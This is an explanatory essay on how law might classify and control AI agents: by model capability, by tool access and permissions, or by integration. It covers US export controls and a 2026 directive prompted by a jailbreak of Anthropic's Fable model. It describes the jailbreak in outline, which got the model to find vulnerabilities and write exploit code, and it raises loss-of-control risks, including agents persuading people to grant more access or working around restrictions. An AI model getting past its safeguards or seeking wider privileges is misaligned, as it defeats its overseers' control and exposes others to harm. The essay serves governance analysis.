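# Classifying general-purpose AI agents for control by their permissions and integration

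## What an AI agent is and what it means to control one

An AI agent is a general-purpose AI model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions, such as sending an email or changing a file, as well as produce text. The same model can power many agents. One might summarise contracts for a law office, while another runs a company's servers and a third helps military staff rank targets. A law restricting agents must specify what it covers, which could be the model and its capabilities, the tools and systems around the model, or the agent's purpose and the people it serves. Export-control law, which governs what goods, software and know-how may leave a country, has faced a similar choice for decades with parts that fit civilian and military machines equally well.

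### How a model becomes an agent

The model is the trained network before anyone attaches tools or accounts to it. It is a very large file of numbers used to turn text into more text. It has no inbox or bank account, and it cannot open a file. Developers change that by embedding it in "software scaffolding" that lets it use tools, according to *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a 2025 summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of a workshop with about 140 experts. The word "agent" long had no agreed definition, and the programmer Simon Willison once gathered 211 definitions from Twitter users. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on a short one, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

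Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electrician's invoice. The scaffolding, an ordinary program that Willison calls the harness, sends the model this request and descriptions of the available tools: search the mailbox, open an attachment, make a payment. The model returns text that names a tool and fills in its settings, in this case a mailbox search for the electrician's name. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. This time the model returns a request to open the attachment. After the harness adds the amount and account number to the text, the model returns a request to make the payment. The loop stops when the model returns a final answer instead of a tool request, or when the harness reaches a limit its developer set.

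The harness, not the model, connects to the mailbox or the bank. It can do so because it holds credentials, which are the passwords, keys or access tokens by which a service recognises an account. Vendors package such links as connectors. OpenAI's consumer agents, called Dots, came with links to the workplace services Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026). A token can have its own limits, so that a mail provider lets its holder read messages but not send them. Whether a requested payment goes through therefore depends on software and credentials outside the model, which somebody can add, narrow or withdraw in minutes without changing the model.

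Companies gave credentials to software long before there were agents. What has changed, Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, argue, is how much an outsider can know in advance. Trading bots and ad-buying platforms pursued fixed objectives within tight bounds, and an observer could for the most part list their possible actions and failures from the design. An agent works out its steps as it goes, and nobody can write the full list beforehand. This matters for classification, because an official who examines a trading bot can read its function off its code, while the file of numbers inside an agent leaves the function open. (Tang and Saadé also warn against confusing this technical sense of "agent" with the legal one, a person who can bind a principal.)

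### Capability, tool access, permission and integration

Four properties of an agent are easy to run together, and a company's customer database is enough to pull them apart.

Capability is what a model can do when it has suitable tools and instructions. A model that can write a correct command for deleting a company's database has that capability even on a laptop with no network connection. Tool access is the set of functions, networks and accounts that the agent can technically reach; some authors call these affordances. The agent gains access to the database once its harness has an administrator's password. A permission is an action the agent is authorised to take with the tools it can reach. The company may authorise it to read customer records and forbid it to delete them, although the password allows both. Integration means building the agent into a larger system, so that the system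 acts on the agent's output. If the company's billing software closes every account the agent marks as fraudulent, the agent is integrated into billing, even if it has no tool for closing accounts.

In practice, the most common mismatch is between access and permission, much as a cleaner with a master key can enter rooms that the contract puts off limits. An inspector can establish access by looking at credentials and network settings, but may find the permission only in an instruction, a contract or a company policy. Sources also use the terms differently. NIST's "tool permissions" mostly describe whether a tool can write or only read, which is a fact about access. Tang and Saadé recommend revising or revoking authorisation in light of an agent's behaviour, so a legal category that depends on permissions would have to allow for changes in them.

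Integration is also a matter of degree, so a rule based on it would have to set a threshold. Interconnects' *The AI agent spectrum* describes increasingly integrated versions of an email assistant. A basic version sorts incoming mail and answers a few messages, a fuller one answers more and works with the calendar, and the most integrated one connects to many applications and is involved in most of its user's digital life.

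### One model in three deployments

Imagine one model, the same file in the same version, at work in three places.

A law firm uses a general-purpose AI model as a document assistant. It can search a folder of the firm's files and answer questions about them, but it cannot alter files or send messages. A software company uses the same model as a coding agent, with access to a command line, the company's code and credentials for the live systems that customers depend on. This agent can rewrite the code and deploy it, and a bad command could take the service down. An armed force uses the model in a targeting workflow, where it reads sensor reports and intelligence files and sends a ranked list of possible targets to the software that officers use to plan strikes.

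If the law classifies by model capability, a law firm's document assistant, a software company's coding agent and a military targeting component count as one item, because all three use the same model. NIST's workshop summary offers a grid for classifying by access, which crosses read-only, constrained-write and full write access with trusted and untrusted environments. Looking things up in a trusted collection of documents is read-only access, and a coding agent in a trusted repository has full write access. The grid doesn't account for military purpose, so a targeting component that only reads files on a closed military network is grouped with the document assistant. Classifying by use and user instead groups the document assistant with the coding agent, since both do civilian office work, and puts the targeting component in a separate class. Only classifying by integration, meaning where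 the output goes and what it sets in motion, separates the targeting component from the document assistant without asking who the customer is.

The answer also affects people who have nothing to do with military targeting. If the three count as one item, a rule strict enough for the armed force's deployment also restricts the law firm, and a rule lenient enough for the law firm leaves the armed force's deployment unrestricted. If they count as three items, the same file's legal status changes when somebody adds a password or a data feed, and an authority needs some way to find out.

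### What a legal control does

A legal control attaches a consequence to whatever fits a description, and the consequence takes a few common forms. A list names the things that a set of rules covers, and it has an effect only through other duties that refer to it. A licence requirement forbids an act, such as sending software abroad, until an authority approves it, whereas a prohibition forbids the act outright. A duty to register is lighter, since it requires a firm to make itself known without deciding whether any particular sale may go ahead, but it can still apply broadly. Under the American rules on arms exports, a company that manufactures defense articles must register even if it exports nothing, and manufacturing them once is enough, according to *Subpart B—General Policies and Processes* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

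A rule can define what it covers by the item, its setting, or its use and user. American drone rules use all three. Whether a hobbyist must register a drone depends on its weight, any drone needs authorisation to fly in controlled airspace around an airport, and a pilot who flies for business needs a certificate that a hobbyist does not. For AI, a rule based on the item would depend on the model, perhaps through a compute threshold, which uses the number of training operations as a proxy for capability. A rule based on the setting would depend on the agent's tool access, permissions and integration, and one based on use and user would depend on what the agent is for and who runs it.

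The choice also determines what information each party needs. A developer can test its own model but may never learn that an armed force has built it into a targeting workflow. A company that connects an agent to live servers knows which credentials it gave the agent, but may know little about what the model could do with others. A seller who must vouch for the end use relies partly on what the buyer discloses.

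### The two American export regimes

The United States has two main systems of export control for goods, software and technology. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the military items on the US Munitions List. Exporting these items requires the department's approval unless an exemption applies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items (those with civil as well as military, terrorism or weapons-of-mass-destruction applications), purely civilian goods, and military items too minor for the ITAR. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List are labelled EAR99 under BIS's *Part 734*. Only a relatively small share of exports subject to the EAR requires a licence application, according to BIS's *Part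 730*, the introduction to the regulations.

Both systems combine several triggers for control, though the ITAR keep them further apart. Under the EAR, a licence requirement can follow from the item and the country of destination, or from the end use or end user. A change of end use within one foreign country counts as a regulated transfer even if the item never moves. Under a note in the eCFR's *§ 120.3 Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, the intended use of an article after export is not, by itself, a factor in deciding whether the ITAR apply. Use matters at the licensing stage, because the eCFR's *Part 125—Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* limits a licence to the items, end uses and parties that it describes. For unlisted parts and programs, both regimes use a defined test of whether an item is "specially designed".

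BIS has defended the length of its list by arguing that technical parameters give exporters "precise, objective criteria", while broader wording would leave them dependent on officials' interpretations. Anyone proposing to classify agents by setting or purpose has to answer that argument, while those who would classify them by model need to find parameters that reflect what matters for control.

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, known as a "deemed export", and a demonstration or an oral briefing can be enough. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* applies this rule to source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not to object code, the form that machines run. Releases to naturalised citizens or permanent residents are not covered, according to BIS's guidance on *Deemed exports*. Under the EAR, a person's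 nationality depends on their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR treat the release as an export to every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's compliance guide *Key Definitions*.

Deemed exports matter for agents because an agent can release controlled technology in a conversation. Suppose an engineering firm gives a document assistant access to a folder of controlled design data, and a foreign engineer on a work visa asks it how to make a certain part. If the answer reveals controlled technology, the firm has, on the face of the rule, made an export, even though no file has crossed a border and the model itself may not be on any control list. The legal problem comes from the data the assistant can access and the person asking.

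### Agents on general sale

Until recently the choice of trigger mattered mainly to specialists, but by December 2026 agents with access to private accounts were a consumer product. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI first limited its Dots agents to a $100 plan, then opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month and extended them to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets them access. They compete with Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct. Parvez (2026) writes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that Muse and Dots can reach emails, logins and calendar events.

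OpenAI launched Dots on GPT-6 Astra, a model that already existed, and gave each agent a cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Customers then decide much of what their agents can reach. One subscriber may connect only a calendar, while another on the same plan connects a work mailbox and a shopping account. The model can also change while an agent's access to its owner's accounts stays the same. Forlini reported that in November OpenAI began routing Dots' tasks among several models to save computing power, so an agent may run on one model for a grocery order and on another for a harder task.

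## The case for controlling by model capability

The law firm's document assistant, the software company's coding agent and the armed force's targeting component all run on the same file of model weights. People who want the law to control that file rather than the tools around it argue first that it is hard to make and easy to copy. The fullest official version of their case is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in the last days of the Biden administration.

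### Hard to make, easy to copy

Training a leading model takes vast amounts of data and thousands of advanced chips running for several months or longer. This produces the weights, the numbers the model learns in training. BIS reasoned that a hostile government that obtained everything else, such as the model's architecture and supporting code, would still have nothing usable unless it also had the weights or the chips to train its own model. Only a handful of companies train models on this scale. Controlling models instead of tool access therefore lets a regulator watch those companies rather than track everybody who connects an agent to a mailbox or a server.

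The natural time to inspect a model is also after the developer finishes it and before any customer has it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called in a June 2026 essay for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party". According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block a model if the tests showed it to be unacceptably risky.

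The strongest argument for controlling by model capability is that model weights can be stolen. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run them on their own machines, write their own harness and give it whatever credentials they have. Limits on tools that the developer set, or that a law imposed on the developer, then do not restrict what that copy can do. BIS added that a thief with the weights can more easily remove the developer's safeguards, and that a terrorist organisation might permanently gain the model's full range of capabilities. It also thought that after one such theft, it would be difficult to stop the weights from spreading further.

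This argument holds even if a model can do little harm without tools, since a thief can supply the tools. But it supports controlling only who can get the weights. It doesn't cover people who use a model through a website, because they never hold the weights, or models whose weights have been published, because anyone can already download them. BIS accepted both limits in its 2025 rule, which exempted published weights. The rule also put no new restriction on access through apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software send requests to a model on its developer's servers.

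### Counting operations

A rule about capable models needs a way to identify them, and both the European Union and the United States settled on counting the arithmetic that goes into training. Each addition or multiplication counts as one operation. A common rule of thumb estimates the total from the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, mostly weights) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text:

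operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25, operations. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the total, to 1.2 × 10^26.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may argue that its model should not be in this class, and the Commission may add a model that falls below the threshold, so training compute alone does not settle a model's classification.

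The AI Diffusion rule set a threshold ten times higher and imposed stricter requirements. It added a category to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10^26 operations or more. The European duties would cover both models in the example, but the American rule would cover only the larger one. Sending 4E091 weights to any country required a licence, which BIS would refuse by default for most destinations. Companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 partner jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could use an exception if they met security conditions. The rule also applied to models that foreign developers trained on chips made with American technology.

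BIS called compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, relying on research showing that, for a fixed architecture, more compute goes with better performance. A developer also sets a compute budget before training, so it knows in advance whether the rule will apply. It could not know this if the rule depended on tests of the finished model. BIS chose 10^26 based on its judgement of which models could still be contained. Weights of models below that level were already on servers around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable models, so BIS thought controlling them would be useless. Government experts expected the next generation of models to lower the barriers to dangerous activity significantly.

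BIS exempted published weights for reasons that it said held "for now". It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. The exemption also affected closed models. If a published model matched the performance of a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer operations would also drop out of the controlled category, since there would be no reason to steal them when a better model was free. Officials were to compare models on widely used benchmarks, so measured capability could move a threshold that was initially set by compute.

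None of this took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, saying it stifled American innovation. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in May 2026 that the announcement had only begun the process of rescinding it and that the text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, though many later accounts describe the rule as rescinded. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) likewise found in mid-2026 that BIS was not enforcing the rule but had not formally withdrawn it.

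### What a count leaves out

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that compute thresholds replace the hard question of which uses of AI amount to weaponisation with an easier one about "what can be counted and controlled". They attribute this to the habits of export control, in which agencies write thresholds, license shipments and audit infrastructure, methods that suit chips but not intentions.

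Gupta and Reddie give examples from both ends of the scale. Ukraine's military uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models, on modest hardware. A dataset of Chinese origin called Zhousidun is used to train a system that identifies radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. No threshold near 10^26 would cover either. At the other end, Chinese firms trained leading general-purpose models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export rules. Gupta and Reddie also see a political weakness. Because nobody had defined the harm that the Diffusion rule was meant to prevent, Commerce could drop it by citing burdens on industry and diplomacy, without having to show that the danger was smaller than its predecessors thought.

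BIS had already conceded part of this, writing that better measures of capability might appear and that it would consider them. A defender can add that the rule was never meant to catch small military systems. A program that only recognises destroyers cannot run a company's servers, and controls on military items and end uses cover such programs. This seems right for general-purpose agents. The DeepSeek example is harder to answer, because if developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, a fixed compute threshold will catch fewer of the models it was meant to catch.

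The remedy Gupta and Reddie propose is more compatible with capability controls than their critique suggests. They would treat a system as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to cause it, whatever its developer intended. They want regularly updated benchmarks to measure that capability. A regulator could adopt this second test and still control models by what they can do, but it would lose the convenience of a number that developers know before they start.

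### The directive of 12 June 2026

When the United States restricted a general-purpose model, it named the model rather than setting a numerical threshold. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic put Fable on general sale with strong safeguards. It supplied Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor an exchange and block requests or answers that look like harmful hacking.

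Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. An administration official gave the jailbreak as the reason for the export controls that followed, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), though the official said the jailbroken model was Mythos. The official also said the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Another official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", a remark repeated by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

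Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before sending either model abroad, moving it between or within foreign countries, or releasing it to a foreign person in the United States, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Diffusion rule, though broad, had let American companies' foreign staff work with controlled weights without a licence.

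Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases.

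The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic described a few minor flaws. When it later tested other models on them, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also described the capabilities in Amazon's report as not cutting-edge. Officials may have been alarmed less by these flaws than by the jailbreaks that might come next. CyberScoop reported that Amazon's findings had convinced them that jailbreaks giving access to Fable's more dangerous capabilities were close.

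### Is using a hosted model an export?

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It says the tool is not new but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

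Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, an end-use and end-user control, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user or use in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used this second provision to restrict two named models for every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons as well as Russian intelligence officers. The directive was therefore in effect a control on the models, although its legal form was partly based on the user.

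Whether it was lawful depends largely on what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates the possibilities:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt, so a control on them would reach the company's foreign staff and almost no one else.
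- **The outputs.** The EAR cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and an answer that helped somebody build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. The letter, however, named the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make.
- **Access to the running model.** This is what the letter restricted in practice, and it has the weakest support in earlier rules.

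BIS had taken the opposite position on access in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown found the opinions still posted on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to such use, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

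Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar view from the wording of the rules. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights, architecture or code. The essay considers what is probably the government's best reply, that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay responds that engineers can also work back from object code to source code, with difficulty, yet the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison depends on distillation being similarly laborious, but the exclusion does show that BIS has tolerated some leakage before.

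Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government had at least a "facially plausible legal framework". The Harvard essay, written afterwards, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), a letter of 18 June from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members from both parties asked as much about the standard for the restriction as about the authority for it. They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had judged them all by one standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction. These questions are awkward for a capability control because, if the capability in Amazon's report was the trigger, the control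 should have covered every model that had it, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the bureau had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing body, had done the technical assessment, and that the letter, unlike licence applications, had not needed review by other departments.

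### Model or safeguards?

Commerce lifted the restriction in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Organisations on an attached list no longer needed a licence, nor did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. The letter did not lift the requirement for Fable. For four days, one underlying model therefore had two legal statuses, which a control based only on capability could not have produced. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, to users the government had approved by name.

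On 30 June Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The remedy Anthropic describes for Fable is a new classifier rather than a new model. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, but it also stops harmless coding work more often. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to say why the directive was needed. Lutnick announced that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

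The settlement therefore depended mainly on Fable's safeguards and on who used Mythos. Capability mattered earlier, when the government decided which product to look at. It plays the same role in the commitments Anthropic made at the end of June. The company promised officials early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.

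The episode still supports one argument for model controls, that the weights of a capable model should be closely guarded. Anthropic could add a classifier within weeks because every request to Fable passed through systems run by the company or its cloud partners. If somebody had copied the weights in June, Anthropic could not have applied the classifier to that copy. The episode gives much less support to treating each use of a hosted model as an export of its weights.

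Officials believe the government still holds this power. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the president's executive order of 2 June. The order set up voluntary government access to new models up to 30 days before release. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The threat of such controls makes the scheme seem less voluntary. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce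 under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He had thought the Biden administration's proposals flawed and too complex, but at least predictable.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, doubts that laws designed to control things can govern capabilities that customers access over a network. Mayer Brown suggests a more conventional approach, in which BIS would identify the technical parameters that concern it and publish them in a temporary category of the control list. Every developer could then check its models against the same description.

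### The bills before Congress

Three proposals pending in December 2026 would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over frontier models, the most capable at any given time. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator inside the department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. All three use the model as the main trigger for regulation, but at different points.

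Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet beforehand. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so that it could intervene before a model was finished. It also has a trigger based on conduct, since developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

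## The case for controlling by permissions, tools and integration

The three bills before Congress would have officials judge a frontier model largely before anyone has decided what to connect it to. People who would rather control permissions and connections think this is too early to tell how dangerous the model will be, because one copy may only be able to search a law firm's folder while another can rewrite a company's live code. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that "artifact-centric" rules, which focus on discrete models or systems, will probably miss risks that arise when companies put agents to work.

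### Harm needs a route

An agent that cannot send email cannot send fraudulent email, however well it writes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) build much of their *Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, on this observation. They argue that a model's capabilities limit what an agent could do, and that the tools and accounts around it partly determine how much of that it can do in practice. An email account lets it contact people, while control of cloud accounts and their credentials lets it obtain more computing power or give itself wider privileges.

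An operator can also close such a route quickly, without retraining the model or making it less useful to everyone else. A rule based on access could therefore let a law firm use the strongest model available to read contracts, and restrict only agents that can do damage. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, want safeguards tailored to the deployment because agents built on the same model can differ greatly depending on their tools and environment.

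The argument is weaker for harm done through text. A person can read an answer and act on it, so an agent with only a chat window can still affect the world through its users. In the Fable jailbreak, for example, removing the agent's tools would have made no difference, because whoever asked for the exploit code could have used it elsewhere.

Limits on tools also do little to stop someone who has stolen a model's weights and can give it new tools. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls that operate while a model is running, rates action permissions as ready for use where the company deploying the agent cooperates and the adversary is an ordinary user. It rates them lower if the adversary can fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes), although controls that run outside the model may hold up better.

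### Narrowing what an agent can reach

Stix and colleagues call a framework based on capabilities and propensities (what a model tends to do in real use) "intuitive and ideal", but they doubt that officials can use one yet. They are concerned with loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system and serious harm follows. Researchers disagree about which capabilities would make this possible, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, and what level of skill is dangerous. For example, it is unclear whether a system would need to be able to copy itself.

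Company thresholds did not resolve the uncertainty about capability. In 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for automated AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind's depended on whether a model had substantially sped up AI progress. There was also no agreed way to assess capabilities that become dangerous only in combination. This uncertainty is the strongest reason to avoid model controls when the risk is loss of control. It is a weaker reason in cybersecurity, where testers can check directly whether a model finds and exploits flaws.

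The Playbook instead proposes intervening on an agent's deployment context, affordances (tool access) and permissions. Deployment context combines the agent's intended use with the environment where it works. Affordances and permissions need separate limits because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies, a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised.

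Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects and if the setting is so complex, or leaves so little time to respond, that one failure could quickly set off others. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research itself. They would rule out a few deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. Within the same armed force, they count an agent working in a targeting system as high-stakes, but not one transcribing archive documents. NIST's read-and-write grid misses this distinction. The Playbook can make it only by considering what the agent is for, so it borrows from controls on end use.

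The advice for affordances and permissions is to grant only what the task requires, a long-standing principle of computer security known as least privilege. Stix and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises and answers one person's email. The proposed assistant has a mail account, read access to a calendar, the internet and the computer's files, and permission to read, send and delete messages and to download attachments. It doesn't need internet access to answer mail, and it doesn't need permission to delete messages because it can archive old ones without the risk of losing them permanently.

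The owner can then narrow the access that remains. Because the assistant could attach any file on the computer to an outgoing message, the owner might limit it to one folder or approve each message before it goes out. A calendar that shows only free and busy times would let it arrange meetings without seeing what the appointments are. Showing it one email thread at a time would keep it from leaking the rest of the inbox, but would also make it less useful. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes finer limits, such as permission to read only certain rows of a database. An agent that passed part of its job to another agent could give it only the access needed for that part.

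Capability still matters. Stix and colleagues want the owner to consider what each permission would let the particular model do, and to reassess the decision if a more capable model replaces it. OpenAI already routes Dots' tasks among several models, so applying this strictly would mean assessing every model in the pool. Stix and colleagues also foresee two longer-term problems. Companies and governments will want to give capable agents wide access because much of the benefit comes from it, and future systems might persuade people to grant them more access or find ways around the restrictions. By their own account, the framework suits present agents better than much more capable ones.

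### How much the user decides

An agent with wide access may do little on its own if it has to consult somebody before each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a choice developers make, separate from the model's capability. In their running example, only the user's role changes. The agent keeps the same model, computer and tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and the user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

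| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports when asked. |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the tasks. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking for advice along the way. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over. |
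| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it needs a login, gets stuck or reaches an action that needs approval. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity logs and switch it off, but cannot redirect it. |

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from "agency", which for them depends largely on an agent's tools. An agent that does calculations in the background all day, with a calculator as its only tool, has high autonomy but low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. A regulator could limit either. It could, for instance, let an agent have production credentials only if a person approves each change.

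*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes "autonomy certificates" to make limits on an agent's autonomy visible to others. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To get one, the developer would give an outside body a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent stays at or below that level. The body would run private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. According to the published version of the paper, the issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company.

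Each certificate would apply to a particular model, set of prompts and tools, and working environment. Adding a tool that can change a database could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it, perhaps by a quicker procedure if the change was small. This would suit a company that builds an agent for one job but work poorly for consumer agents, because a subscriber who connects a mailbox to a Dots agent changes its tools. Unless the certificate covered a range of tools in advance, customers could invalidate it every day without the developer doing anything.

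The proposed test has a weakness too. Testers would run the agent on a set of tasks without help and rate it level 5 if it reached a chosen success rate. If it fell short, they would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeded. But an agent that stops to wait for approval and one that isn't capable enough would both fail the first round, and they could end up with the same rating. The rating would then mix capability with the design choice that Feng and colleagues want to measure separately from it.

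A lower level of autonomy also does not always mean a lower risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money unaided with one that needs a single approval to do so, and conclude that the two pose similar risks.

### How far an action reaches

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy and three other scales. Efficacy is how much the agent can affect its environment, goal complexity runs from no goal to goals the agent generates itself, and generality runs from no ability in any field to the full range of human cognitive work. Together the scores form an "agentic profile". A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity but 2 for generality, since it only drives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a model from 2024, gets 3 for autonomy, efficacy and generality and 4 for goal complexity. A rule would therefore prioritise Claude if it targeted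 generality and the car if it targeted efficacy.

Efficacy is the scale closest to tools and integration. It combines the agent's degree of control with the kind of environment it acts in:

| Degree of control | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

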